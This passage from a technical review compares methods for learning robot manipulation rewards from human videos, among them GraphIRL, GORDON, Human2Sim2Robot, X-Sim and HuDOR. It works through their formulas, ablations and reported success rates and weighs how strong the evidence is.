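In the real-robot tests, GraphIRL beat the hand-written reward by two trials in Push and lost by one trial in each of the other two tasks, so the totals are equal. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The paper emphasises the win in Push, but the results are better evidence that a reward learned from videos can match a simple hand-written one, which is still useful because nobody had to write the learned reward. GraphIRL's advantage over XIRL is much larger and appears in every task.

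The result in simulated Push is stronger, with GraphIRL at 83.2% and the hand-written reward at 51.2%. GraphIRL lost this advantage in a different simulated pushing environment, which used the same human videos and a goal that changed position between attempts. There, GraphIRL reached 45.5%, the hand-written reward 61.3% and XIRL 12.5%.

Other researchers have had less success with the method. When Protopapa and colleagues tested GraphIRL for comparison on their own simulated tasks, it reached 34.6% on a 2D task of moving objects into matching regions and no more than 3.8% on any of six 3D tasks, such as taking an umbrella out of a stand. They trained it on 25 demonstrations for each 3D task, all performed by a remote-controlled robot in simulation. Most of these tasks also had several stages, so the results are better evidence of the method's range than of whether the original experiments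 were sound.

### Which parts of the method matter

Two further experiments on simulated Push measure separately how much the interaction network and the amount of video contribute. They used a shorter training run, so the full method scores 80.4% here rather than 83.2%.

In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues replaced the interaction network with a plain one that received all the objects' data as a single long list, and success fell to 61%. Explicitly comparing pairs of objects therefore helps, but even the plain network did far better than XIRL's 18.7%, even though XIRL trained for longer. Most of the improvement over XIRL seems to come from using boxes instead of pixels. Consistent with this, GraphIRL and XIRL performed about equally well in a simulated sweeping game where the videos looked like the robot's own surroundings.

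The second experiment reduced the number of videos:

| Share of the 198 videos | Success in simulated Push |
|---|---|
| 25% | 67.0% ± 17.6 |
| 50% | 75.5% ± 1.9 |
| 75% | 77.6% ± 4.0 |
| 100% | 80.4% ± 5.4 |

The figures after the ± signs show how much the results varied among five training runs. With a quarter of the videos, about 49 clips, the average was still above the hand-written reward's 51.2%, but the runs differed widely. Doubling the number to about 99 made the results much more consistent, and adding more videos after that brought only small gains. Kumar and colleagues tested this only on Push, where a single cube moves to a single goal. A task with more objects or stages could need many more videos.

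### Putting appearance back

Representing objects as boxes keeps irrelevant differences in appearance from affecting the reward, but it also discards differences the task depends on. If the task is to put the ripe tomato in the bowl and leave the green one, two boxes of equal size don't show which tomato is ripe.

*VIRL* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds visual information to each node. One network extracts features from the image of each object, and another combines the objects into a graph. Huang and colleagues train the system to align videos in time, as GraphIRL does, and also to reconstruct the objects in the scene from the embedding. Reconstruction discourages the network from discarding details that aren't needed for alignment. The reward is again based on the distance to a goal frame in the embedding. Huang and colleagues report that VIRL handled tasks that require both visual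 detail and an overview of the scene, worked in settings that did not appear in the demonstrations, and had the highest success rate of the methods they tested on a real robot. A potential drawback is that appearance can again influence the reward. This caused trouble for XIRL, although VIRL examines the appearance of separate objects rather than the whole image.

### The hand remains in the graph

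GraphIRL still represents the demonstrator's body, but only as a box. The hand is a node in the graphs built from the human videos, and the robot's gripper replaces it during practice. The method therefore doesn't meet the first section's definition of an object-centric reward.

In the mug example, all three codes in the average depend on the hand's position and the size of its box, because the mug's and coaster's codes each include a term for that object paired with the hand. Suppose the mug is 10 cm from the coaster. A hand wrapped round the mug has a broad box that overlaps the mug's, while a stick pushing from behind may have a long, thin box that barely touches it. The two scenes have different embeddings and, in general, different rewards.

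Training can reduce this difference only if the videos include similar variation. Cycle-consistency encourages the network to ignore whatever varies among demonstrations at the same stage, such as hand size. If every demonstrator uses a bare hand, training doesn't encourage the network to ignore the difference between a hand and a stick. Also, if the clips end with people's hands still on the mug, the goal embedding includes a hand at the coaster, so a robot can lose reward for withdrawing its gripper after putting the mug down.

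The reward for Reach has to include the hand or gripper, because no object moves in that task and success means only that the hand or gripper reaches the marker. In Peg in Box, the peg is tied to the robot and moves with it. Only Push separates the object's motion from the body's, so it is the best of the three tasks for testing whether the reward has captured an effect on the world.

The hand node may also help explain the good result in simulated Push. The hand-written reward, like the mug reward, doesn't change until the robot touches the cube, whereas GraphIRL's reward can in principle rise earlier, as the gripper approaches. Kumar and colleagues did not test this explanation by removing the hand node, and one of their plots is evidence against it. In a failed attempt where the cube never moved towards the goal, the reward showed no progress either.

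## Removing the robot from the graph and splitting long tasks into stages

Like GraphIRL, GORDON (Protopapa et al., August 2026) measures the distance to a finished scene, but it first removes the robot from the graph. In a task with several steps, such as opening a box and putting two shoes in it, a single distance to the finished scene gives the robot little guidance about what to do next. GORDON therefore splits the task into stages, which it finds from sudden rises in its own reward, and trains a separate policy for each stage.

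### The graph without the robot

Each node in GORDON's graph contains an object's bounding box, in 2D or 3D, and its class, such as "shoe" or "box". GraphIRL's nodes have no class. Each edge records the distance between two boxes. A graph neural network then produces a code for each node by message passing, which combines the node's own data with data from its neighbours, so the mug's code also reflects where the coaster is.

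Message passing puts information about the gripper into the mug's code, so ignoring the gripper's code at the end wouldn't remove it. Protopapa and colleagues set the robot node's data to zero and delete its edges before message passing begins. The robot's posture then can't affect the embedding, so the reward meets the first section's definition of an object-centric reward.

GraphIRL gives every node's code the same weight in the average. GORDON uses a weighted average,

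h̄ = Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = (1 + (α − 1) · activeᵢ)(1 − robotᵢ).

Here hᵢ is the code of node i, activeᵢ is 1 if the object has moved and 0 otherwise, and robotᵢ is 1 for the robot and 0 for everything else. The researchers set α to 2. If the gripper has started to push the mug but the coaster hasn't moved, the weights are as follows.

| Node | Weight in GORDON | Share of the average | Share in GraphIRL |
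|---|---|---|---|
| Mug (moved) | (1 + 1) × 1 = 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Coaster (still) | (1 + 0) × 1 = 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Gripper (moved) | (1 + 1) × 0 = 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

A small network turns this average into the final embedding.

An object becomes active when the centre of its box moves by more than 0.5% of the box's diagonal (about 0.7 mm for the mug) over 40 frames. It then stays active for the rest of the attempt, because an object that has reached its target still matters for representing which steps are complete. Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues give this reason in an earlier workshop paper, *Graph-Based Reward Learning and Automatic Subtask Discovery for Long-Horizon Manipulation*.

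This rule makes the embedding depend on the past. A mug that the robot has moved and put back gets a different weight from one it never touched. The embedding can also jump at the first touch, when the mug's share of the total weight rises from a half to two thirds although the scene has barely changed. None of the published experiments compares α = 2 with equal weights, so it is unclear how much the extra weight helps.

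### Alignment, reconstruction and the completion bonus

Training minimises the sum of two losses,

L = L_tcc + 0.5 L_rec.

The first is the cycle-consistency loss that GraphIRL also uses. The second penalises another network's errors in reconstructing every object's class and bounding box from the embedding of the whole scene. As in VIRL, reconstruction helps to preserve details that alignment doesn't need, some of which could distinguish a failed attempt from a successful one.

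The basic reward is −‖z − g‖, where z is the embedding of the current scene and g is again the average embedding of the final frames. Unlike GraphIRL's reward, this one doesn't square the distance. In the earlier example with embeddings of 0, 2 and 4, the reward would be −4, −2 and 0, so it would increase as much in the second half of the task as in the first.

GORDON then adds a bonus for completing the task:

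r = −‖z − g‖ + 5 · [p ≥ τ].

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A small classifier estimates p, the probability that the task is complete, from the embedding. The researchers train the classifier to recognise the last 3% of each demonstration as complete and the rest as incomplete. They choose the threshold τ separately for each task, using demonstrations kept aside for validation.

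### Is the robot noise or information?

To test whether the reward separates good attempts from bad ones, Protopapa and colleagues totaled the rewards for each recorded attempt to put two shoes in a box, then divided the average total for successful attempts by the average total for failed ones. Both averages are negative, and successes should be closer to zero, so a lower ratio is better. For example, a ratio of 0.629 means that if the failures average −1,000, the successes average −629.

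They repeated the test with the colours of the scene and objects changed, and again with random errors added to the boxes in every frame. These errors typically moved a box's centre by about 1 cm along each axis and changed its size by about 5%.

| Method | Standard | Changed colours | Noisy boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL | 0.898 | 1.759 | not tested |
| GraphIRL with the robot | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.785 |
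| GraphIRL without the robot | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| GORDON with the robot | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| GORDON without the robot | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.583 |

Masking the robot improves GORDON but makes GraphIRL worse, plausibly because the gripper's position shows which object the robot is handling. GORDON may no longer need this clue because it already has the objects' classes and a record of which ones have moved, both of which GraphIRL lacks. Even with the robot included, GORDON does better than both versions of GraphIRL in the standard test, so masking can't be its only advantage.

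When the colours change, XIRL's ratio rises above 1, meaning failed attempts earned higher rewards than successful ones. The graph methods' ratios don't change, but this was guaranteed because their bounding boxes came from the simulator rather than from a detector run on the images. A real detector might miss an object in an unfamiliar colour.

The results with noisy boxes are harder to interpret. Protopapa and colleagues attribute the decline of the unmasked GORDON to errors in the robot's box, but GraphIRL also includes that box and its ratio hardly changed. The masked GORDON improved with noise for no obvious reason, so differences of about 0.05 may not mean much.

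Another weakness is that the ratio changes when both totals shift by the same amount. If successes total −60 and failures −100, it is 0.6, but subtracting another 100 from both gives 0.8. This makes comparisons between methods with different reward scales less reliable than comparisons between two versions of one method. The alignment and reconstruction losses do seem to complement each other by this measure, since GORDON scored 0.798 with alignment alone, 0.837 with reconstruction alone and 0.629 with both.

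In the earlier workshop paper's version of the shoe test, however, removing the robot slightly worsened GORDON's ratio, from 0.673 to 0.684, and worsened GraphIRL's from 0.844 to 1.098. That paper describes removing the robot only at the averaging step, so information about the robot would still get in through message passing. This might explain why removal didn't help GORDON, but the other methods' ratios also differ between the two papers, so something else must have changed.

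When Protopapa and colleagues trained policies on a 2D task of moving objects into matching regions, removing the robot from the graph raised GraphIRL's success rate from 0% to 33.7% and GORDON's from 33.3% to 94.6%. These results don't contradict the ratios, because the tasks differ, but they are more direct evidence, because the reward is meant to train a policy. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, and that an accurate measure of progress can still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

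In *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*, Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023) separated the effect of the hand's appearance from that of its position. They trained networks to estimate progress from kitchen videos of people opening drawers, cupboards and fridges, then tested them on 25 recordings of a hand-held grabber doing the same things. They scored how well the estimates put the frames in the right order, with 1 being a perfect match. Unaltered images scored 0.558. Painting out the hand or grabber and filling in the background raised the score to 0.605, and marking its position with a green dot raised it to 0.614. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing the agent's appearance, and its position added a little.

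The position is most useful before contact because GORDON's reward, like the mug reward in the first section, can't guide the arm towards an object it hasn't touched yet.

Removing other irrelevant parts of the scene can also help. The method in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* normally predicts the motion of points on relevant objects only. When the researchers included every point in the scene, the reward became noisier and a simulated robot took longer to learn to open a microwave.

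### Finding stages from jumps in the reward

Consider the reward during a successful demonstration of the shoe task. It rises while the lid opens. It then stays nearly constant while the arm travels to the first shoe, since the graph doesn't include the arm, and rises again as the shoe goes into the box. In simplified form, the basic reward at ten evenly spaced moments might be

−9, −9, −6, −6, −6, −3, −3, −3, 0, 0.

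The first two jumps mark when the box has been opened and when the first shoe has been placed. Cutting the demonstration at these points gives three stages. Protopapa and colleagues stretch or compress the demonstrations to a common length and look for large changes in the slope of the reward. They don't fix the number of stages in advance. It depends on how large a change must be to count. The workshop paper marked eight phases on the reward curve for this task, including reaching for and lifting each shoe, but the later experiments use three stages.

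For three of the four long tasks, the researchers plot the stage boundaries they found next to the stage endings that the simulator recorded. The two match closely, although the paper doesn't report an average error.

Other methods find stages differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Visual Decomposer*, start from the last frame of a video and work backwards, using an existing image embedding. As long as each earlier frame is farther from the last frame in the embedding, they treat the frames as one stage. The first frame that breaks this pattern becomes the goal of the preceding stage, and the search continues from there. This requires no task-specific training. Protopapa and colleagues object that jumps in a general-purpose image embedding don't always correspond to meaningful steps, but they didn't compare the two methods experimentally. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025),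 in *SARM*, use natural-language descriptions of the subtasks, which GORDON doesn't need. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gets stages from unlabelled expert videos, and combines a reward for reaching the next stage with one for progress within the current stage.

GORDON trains a new embedding, reward and policy for each stage, using only that stage's part of the demonstrations. The goal of the first-shoe stage is the average scene at the end of that stage, so the second shoe should stay where it is. GORDON starts each policy's practice from varied scenes that the previous policy might leave, to prepare it for imperfect earlier stages.

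When the robot performs the whole task, it switches to the next policy once it detects that the current stage is complete. Between stages, a conventional motion planner moves the arm to the next policy's starting position. This may partly make up for the lack of guidance before contact.

### Results on long tasks

Protopapa and colleagues tested four long tasks in simulation. For each task and method, they trained five policies from different random starting points and ran each policy 16 times. They compared GORDON with GraphIRL, XIRL and two versions of a hand-written reward that used the simulator's exact information. One version used a single reward for the whole task, and the other used a separate reward for each stage, with the stages also chosen by hand.

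They also included published results for *RoboHorizon* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2025), a system in which a language model divides the task into stages and writes the rewards. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the variation among the five policies after the ± sign.

| Task | Staged hand-written rewards | RoboHorizon | GORDON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | 62.5 ± 39.9 | 48.2 | 95.0 ± 11.2 |
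| Put shoes in a box | 68.7 ± 39.0 | 31.2 | 81.5 ± 12.0 |
| Take shoes out of a box | 41.2 ± 39.9 | 36.5 | 56.2 ± 33.1 |
| Empty a container | 23.8 ± 12.0 | 40.5 | 64.8 ± 9.6 |
| Average | 49.0 | 39.1 | 74.4 |

GraphIRL, XIRL and the single hand-written reward all scored 0% on every task, although GraphIRL completed the first stage of the shoe box task, opening the box, in 60.0% of attempts and XIRL did so in 66.2%. Dividing tasks into stages raised the average for hand-written rewards from 0% to 49.0%, so much of GORDON's lead over GraphIRL and XIRL could also come from the division. Those two methods were tested without stages, so their zeros don't show how good their rewards would be within a stage.

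The staged hand-written rewards are a fairer comparison because they use the same procedure for running policies in sequence. GORDON's average is 25 points higher than theirs. The difference is clear for emptying a container, but for taking shoes out of a box, both methods' results vary so much that a 15-point difference could easily be chance. GORDON completed the first stage of the shoe task in 80.0 ± 44.7% of attempts, so four policies must have succeeded every time and the fifth must have failed every time.

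RoboHorizon is the least comparable because it learned from camera images in a different simulator, with 50 demonstrations that included the robot's actions, while GORDON had 25 without actions. Protopapa and colleagues rebuilt the tasks in a faster simulator and compared the two simulators on one short task, taking an umbrella out of a stand. Robots eventually succeeded every time in both, but needed 900,000 practice steps in the original and 150,000 in the new one. The new versions of the long tasks may therefore be easier to learn too.

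On three tasks that don't need stages, GORDON succeeded in 91.2% of attempts at matching objects to regions, 92.5% at taking out the umbrella and 98.8% at putting rubbish in a bin. GraphIRL's best result on them was 34.6%, so the division into stages can't account for the whole difference. The bonus might account for some of it, since Kumar and colleagues' reward for GraphIRL has no bonus.

### Why distance is ambiguous near the goal

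The bonus turned out to be essential for the shoe task. Protopapa and colleagues trained policies with different parts of the reward, and also tried replacing the learned bonus with one based on the simulator's own test of success. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Reward | Open the box | Place first shoe | Place second shoe | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 86.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
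| Simulator's bonus only | 98.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Distance and simulator's bonus | 100.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 |
| Distance and learned bonus | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | 81.5 |

With the distance alone, the robot learned to open the box but almost never placed the first shoe. The simulator's bonus alone was enough to place the first shoe in most attempts, but placing the second required both parts of the reward. The learned bonus's apparent advantage over the simulator's may be due to chance, because the 80% figures again come from one policy in five failing completely.

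Distance is ambiguous near the goal because g is an average of many finished scenes. A shoe lying in the box at an unusual angle could be as far from that average as a shoe balanced on the rim, but in a different direction. Both would get the same basic reward, though only the first is a success. The classifier can still distinguish them because it receives the whole embedding and can learn which differences matter.

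The distance can also discourage the robot from finishing. Suppose the reward per step is −0.1 while the gripper holds the shoe just above the box, 0 once the shoe is inside, and −1 if it falls on the floor. If the robot lets go and the shoe lands in the box with probability p, the average reward per step afterwards is −(1 − p). Letting go is better only if p is above 0.9, so a robot that still drops shoes too often gets more reward by holding on. With a bonus of 5 for each step in which the shoe is in the box, the average becomes 5p − (1 − p), and letting go is better once p exceeds 0.15.

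Image-based rewards have a similar problem. In tests on 400 recordings of real robots, *Dream2Reward* (2026) found that many failed attempts were nearly complete before the robot dropped something or got stuck, and that progress-based rewards often stayed high afterwards. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) reports that the general-purpose models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified about 83% of outcomes correctly but often labeled near misses as successes.

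GORDON's classifier could make this mistake too. All its examples of incomplete scenes come from earlier parts of successful demonstrations, so they may not include a shoe on the rim. Besides producing the wrong reward, a mistake could move the robot on to the next stage too early. *RoboLongR* (2026) similarly notes that a high progress estimate doesn't prove that the robot completed the earlier steps a task requires.

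### From simulated robots to human videos

Protopapa and colleagues state that they mask the robot to focus the reward on changes in the objects, "not for cross-embodiment transfer". A reward that ignores the robot's body seems well suited to learning from people, but they didn't test transfer to another body. Both the remote-controlled demonstrations and the policy training took place in simulation.

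The simulator also supplied the boxes, the classes and the label that identified the robot. With human videos, software would have to recognise the hand to mask it, then locate objects partly hidden behind it. The test with noisy boxes doesn't show whether GORDON would still work with the errors this software might make, because the test's errors were random and independent from frame to frame, whereas a real tracker that loses an object behind a hand can stay wrong for the rest of the video.

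## Rewarding the path an object follows

GraphIRL and GORDON reward a robot for bringing the scene closer to a goal, so the route the objects take matters only through its effect on that distance. A path-following reward compares how the object moves with how it moved in a human video, either moment by moment or goal by goal. It needs no learned measure of progress, so a single video can be enough. But it also rewards the robot for matching every detail of the path in that video, including accidental ones.

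### Three anchor points

Human2Sim2Robot, the system built by Lum and colleagues, rewards a simulated robot for keeping an object close to its recorded pose at each moment. This requires one number for the difference between two poses, and centimetres can't simply be added to degrees. The researchers therefore imagine three anchor points fixed to the object, each at a distance L from its origin along one of its three axes. They add up how far each anchor is from where it should be:

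d = Σ ‖T_goal kᵢ − T_obj kᵢ‖, with i running from 1 to 3.

T_obj is the object's current pose, T_goal is its pose at the same moment of the video, and Tkᵢ is the place where anchor i ends up when the object has pose T. The reward is

r = exp(−αd),

with α = 10 and d in metres. It is 1 when the poses match exactly and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

Suppose the mug's anchors are 10 cm from its centre. If the mug is correctly oriented but 2 cm from where it should be, all three anchors are 2 cm off. If it is in the right place but a quarter turn off about one axis, the anchor on that axis has no error, and the other two are each 10 × √2 cm (about 14 cm) off.

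| Error | Distances of the three anchors | d | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 cm | 0 m | 1.00 |
| 2 cm shift | 2, 2, 2 cm | 0.06 m | 0.55 |
| Quarter turn | 0, 14.1, 14.1 cm | 0.28 m | 0.06 |

L sets how much orientation counts. With anchors at 10 cm, a 2 cm shift lowers the reward as much as a turn of about 17 degrees. Lum and colleagues place theirs at 20 cm by default, so the same shift matches a turn of about 9 degrees. They used one value of L for every task.

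Because of the exponential, the reward is informative only near the path. Reducing d from 0.1 m to zero raises the reward by 0.63, while reducing it from 0.6 m to 0.5 m raises it by 0.004. The goal moves along with the video, however, so a robot that keeps up is always close to it. A robot that falls behind has its attempt cut short. The simulator starts over when d exceeds 0.25 m, which corresponds to a shift of about 8 cm or, with anchors at 20 cm, a turn of about 36 degrees. It also starts over if the palm is more than 25 cm from the object. (The researchers also vary the object's starting position by up to 10 cm along each axis, which would usually break the limit on d at once, so they probably apply it more loosely than they describe.)

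The policy trains in 4,096 parallel simulations on one graphics processor. Training takes 5 to 24 hours per task and gives the policy roughly a year of simulated experience. Throughout, the software varies friction, mass and size by up to 30% and pushes the object at random, so that the policy doesn't depend on exact physics and learns to recover from mistakes.

### The plate experiment

In one task, the robot must put a plate in a dish rack. The plate lies flat on a table next to a heavy box and is too wide for the robot hand to grasp from above. In the video, the demonstrator tilts the plate up against the side of the box, grasps it once it is upright, lifts it and places it in the rack.

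Lum and colleagues trained policies for this task in simulation with four versions of the reward, three times each. They changed only the goal pose in the formula:

- *Full path* uses the plate's recorded pose at every moment.
- *Fixed target* uses its final pose in the rack throughout.
- *Interpolated target* moves the goal from the first pose to the last in a straight line, turning it steadily on the way.
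- *Downsampled path* keeps only some of the recorded poses, so the goal stays still for a while and then jumps.

With the fixed and interpolated targets, the policies tried to move the plate directly through the air to the rack and never picked it up. The fixed target gives almost no guidance when the plate is far from it. If the plate were already upright but 40 cm from its place, d would be 1.2 m and the reward about 0.000006. The interpolated target avoids this problem by starting at the plate's own position, but it soon rises off the table and the plate can't follow. The robot could eventually grasp the plate by tilting it against the box, but to discover this by trial and error, it would have to spend a long time in positions that earn little reward. The policies instead learned behavior that earned smaller, immediate rewards.

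The robot learned fastest and earned the highest reward with the full path. The downsampled path also worked, but the robot learned more slowly and its movements were jerky, because it rushed to each new goal as it appeared. The intermediate poses therefore seem to matter more than their exact timing.

The formula doesn't include the hand or the box. Rewarding the full path still rewards tilting, because the recorded plate rises on one edge before it leaves the table, and the box makes that motion possible. An object's path can therefore reflect part of the method used to move it, even when the reward ignores the body that moved it.

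A reward based on an object's path captures only the part of a demonstration that shows in the object's motion. In one example, a human demonstrator raised a plate with the ring and little fingers before changing grip. The robot hand, which is much larger than a human hand, tilted the plate with its ring finger and clamped it between its index and middle fingers. Both methods move the plate along the same path, so they earn the same reward.

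This is strong evidence that the path helped with this plate, but Lum and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on other tasks, and they report only reward curves and descriptions of behaviour, not success rates. The interpolated target might do just as well on a task where the direct route works, such as sliding a mug across an empty table.

### Seven tasks on a real robot hand

Lum and colleagues transferred their policies to a real four-fingered Allegro hand on a Kuka arm without further training. They tested seven tasks: pushing a snack box against a fixed box, pushing a plate against the fixed box, tilting the snack box on its side, pushing and then tilting the snack box, holding a pitcher over a saucepan, moving an upright plate to the rack, and the full plate task. Each task had one demonstration video and ten trials per method. They gave partial credit on tasks with several steps.

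The researchers compared the policies with three ways of copying the hand:

- *Replay* converts the hand's recorded motion into robot motion and repeats it blindly. On average, it scored 67 percentage points lower than Human2Sim2Robot.
- *Object-aware replay* first shifts and turns the motion to fit the object's new starting pose. It scored 55 points lower.
- *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to imitate 30 such adjusted replays. It scored 68 points lower.

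Object-aware replay did well on tasks that required little precision, such as tilting the snack box. On harder tasks, errors in the estimated hand pose and differences between the two hands caused many failures, and the replay couldn't react when something went wrong. Behaviour cloning could react, but it learned from the same faulty movements, and small deviations grew as the attempt went on.

All three alternatives depend on estimates of the hand throughout the video, and none of them lets the robot practise. The large margins therefore show the value of practice together with the path reward, but not how much this particular reward contributes, since no real-world test used a policy that had practised with a different reward.

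The objects also started close to their positions in the video, within an area of at most 4 by 4 cm. Human2Sim2Robot's failures came mainly from pose errors when the hand hid the object and from policies that had exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. The full plate task was the hardest, because the thin plate easily slipped out of the large hand.

### How much to take from the hand

Human2Sim2Robot uses one piece of information about the demonstrator's hand, its pose shortly before the object moves, as the robot's starting position for practice. Lum and colleagues tested how much this starting position matters by training on the simulated plate task from others. Learning went worst when the robot started from a general resting pose, or with the right hand shape but 20 cm farther away. Starting with an open hand 5 cm above the plate worked slightly better, but the policy still didn't learn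 the task, since approaching from above is a poor way to tilt a plate.

For this task, one hand pose and the plate's path contained enough information, and adding more about the hand did not help. When the researchers added a second reward for keeping the robot's fingertips where the human's had been, the policy learned more slowly and ended up no better. It first improved its imitation of the hand, which didn't always help it move the plate. Replaying the whole hand motion and letting the policy learn only corrections worked much worse, because the corrections couldn't make up for a badly estimated motion.

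### Goals in order, without a timetable

Like Sieb and colleagues' cost function, the reward in Human2Sim2Robot follows the clock, so it penalises a robot for being slower than the demonstrator. Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *X-SIM*, remove this restriction. They pick a series of object poses from the video and give the robot the next one only after it has reached the current one. The main part of their reward is

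r = [1 − tanh(k·d_grip)] + [1 − tanh(α·d_pos)] + [1 − tanh(β·d_rot)] + 2i.

Here d_grip is the distance from the gripper to the object, d_pos and d_rot are the object's position and rotation errors relative to the current goal, and i is that goal's number in the series. Because tanh rises from 0 to 1, each bracket falls from near 1 to near 0 as the corresponding error grows.

The term 2i keeps progress from lowering the reward. When the mug reaches a goal, the position and rotation brackets add up to nearly 2. Both may drop to almost zero if the next goal is far away, but i goes up by one, which adds 2 to the reward. Without this term, a robot could earn more by staying just short of a goal than by reaching it.

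The first bracket rewards the robot for moving its gripper toward the object. This guides the robot before contact without tracking the human hand, but it makes the reward depend on the robot's body, so the reward doesn't meet the first section's strict definition. The dependence is mild, since any robot has some part that it can bring close to a mug.

Dan and colleagues train a policy in simulation with exact object poses, then use its successful attempts to train a second policy that sees only camera images. For each task they collect 500 simulated attempts with varied lighting, viewpoints and starting positions. Because the second policy needs only camera images, the real robot doesn't have to track the object, which removes one source of error. The video and the simulation still require a depth camera, a scan of the surroundings and a mesh of each object.

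The X-Sim experiments used a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper. The five tasks were moving a mustard bottle, putting corn in a basket, putting a shoe on a rack, lining up a letter I with a letter A, and hanging a mug on a holder by its handle. Each method had ten trials per task and earned credit for three stages, such as approaching, grasping and placing. On average, X-Sim made about 30 percentage points more progress than methods that copied the hand's motion. Copying worked fairly well in the kitchen tasks, where a gripper can move much like a hand, but poorly in the tabletop tasks, where a gripper has to move differently.

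On the letter task, X-Sim reached 83.3% average progress and Human2Sim2Robot reached 43.3%. This difference is weak evidence about which reward is better. Dan and colleagues attribute it to what the policies observe, since Human2Sim2Robot needs live estimates of the object's pose and small errors in them can disrupt the policy. Human2Sim2Robot was also designed for hands with several fingers.

The researchers also compared the effort of collecting data on a version of the mustard task with a wider range of starting positions. X-Sim succeeded in 90% of trials with one minute of human video, while a policy that imitated ten minutes of remote-controlled robot demonstrations succeeded in 70%. Scanning the scene and the bottle for X-Sim takes up to three more minutes, and training in simulation adds further time. The scanning time doesn't increase with the number of demonstrations, though, so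 X-Sim's advantage in collection time would grow if a task needed many.

### Practising on the real hand

Guzey and colleagues avoid simulation altogether. In their system, HuDOR, a real Allegro hand on a Kinova arm practises for up to an hour while a camera tracks points on the object. The reward at each moment is

r = −‖δ_robot − δ_human‖,

where δ is the average displacement of the points since the first frame, in pixels. If the card in the video has moved 60 pixels to the right and the robot's card has moved 20, the reward is −40. For the music box, δ also includes the rotation term described earlier, and only the last five frames count.

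An hour is very little time for reinforcement learning, so the robot starts from a human demonstration. A virtual-reality headset records the motion of the demonstrator's fingertips, the robot replays it, and the policy learns only corrections. The researchers also restrict which corrections the policy can try. For sliding a card, it can only adjust the thumb in two directions. Lum and colleagues found that learning corrections worked badly for the plate, but they estimated the hand's poses from a depth-camera video, whereas HuDOR uses the headset's own hand tracking.

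| Task | HuDOR, 1 demonstration | Imitation, 30 demonstrations | Imitation with 3D point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up bread | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Slide and pick up a card | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Open a music box | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Slide paper to the right | 17.3 cm | 4.1 cm | 12 cm |

The imitation policies never practised, so these results again combine the effects of practice and reward. To isolate the effect of the reward, Guzey and colleagues let the robot practise with two alternatives to their own reward. One compared whole camera images. It did about as well on the paper, which filled much of the picture, but failed on the music box, where the camera was close and the robot hand looked too different from the human one.

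The other alternative, comparing individual tracked points, gave inconsistent rewards because the software picks the points separately in each video. Point 7 might be near a corner of the card in one video and near the middle in the other. Averaging avoids this problem because it doesn't require matching points between videos. On three of the tasks, Guzey and colleagues report 2.1 times the performance of common alternative rewards.

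HuDOR measures the displacements in the image, so they are comparable only if the camera films both attempts from about the same place. A person therefore has to demonstrate the task at the robot's own table, and HuDOR can't use a video from the internet.

### Predicting how the object should move next

A reward can also use predicted motion instead of a recording. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* trains a network on first-person videos of many people doing the same task, such as opening a microwave. Given the current image, some points on the relevant object and the fraction of the task's time that has passed, the network predicts where the points will be in the next frame. The method treats this prediction as the way the demonstrators would prefer to move the object in a similar scene.

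For each point, the reward is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and the actual movement, or zero if the cosine is negative. If the microwave door should swing to the left, a point on it that moves left scores 1, one that moves at 45 degrees to the prediction scores about 0.71, and one that moves right or straight up scores 0. The formula sums the rewards for all the points, but the paper gives the result as a value between 0 and 1, so the software presumably takes the average. The reward doesn't depend on how far the points move, so a door that moves slowly in the right direction scores as well as one that moves at the demonstrators' speed.

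This makes the reward less dependent on any one video. If the robot pushes the object off the usual route, the network makes a new prediction from the new position, whereas Human2Sim2Robot would keep comparing the object's position with the original path. Pauses in the videos also do less harm because they affect only the predictions for that moment, while a method that learns how many frames remain until the end will undervalue every scene before a pause.

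The researchers tested the reward on a real Franka arm. They first trained a policy on ten remote-controlled demonstrations, then let it improve over 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. They compared the reward with VIP, an existing reward that measures how close an image is to a picture of the goal. The success rates below are averages over three training runs, with 20 trials each.

| Task | Before practice | After practice with predicted motion | After practice with VIP |
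|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45.0% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Fold a cloth | 45.0% | 73.3% | 8.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40.0% | 56.7% | 21.7% |

Practice with VIP made the robot worse. In one failed attempt, the gripper missed the microwave's handle and pulled back anyway. VIP gave this a moderate reward because the robot had made the right motions, while the predicted-motion reward gave no reward because the microwave hadn't moved. In one run of the cloth task, VIP led the robot to skip the first corner and move its empty gripper to where the fold should end. The comparison somewhat favours predicted motion, since its network was trained separately for each task and VIP is a general model. But the two examples show an advantage of basing the reward only on the object.

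The first version of the reward was always positive, and completing the task ended the attempt, so the robot learned to put off finishing and kept moving the object about. For example, if finishing takes 20 steps at 0.9 each, the robot earns 18, but 60 steps of aimless movement at 0.5 each earn it 30. The researchers subtracted 1 from every reward, which changes the totals to −2 and −30 and makes finishing the better choice. Human2Sim2Robot's rewards are also always positive, but its attempts last as long as the recorded path, so the robot can't gain extra steps by delaying.

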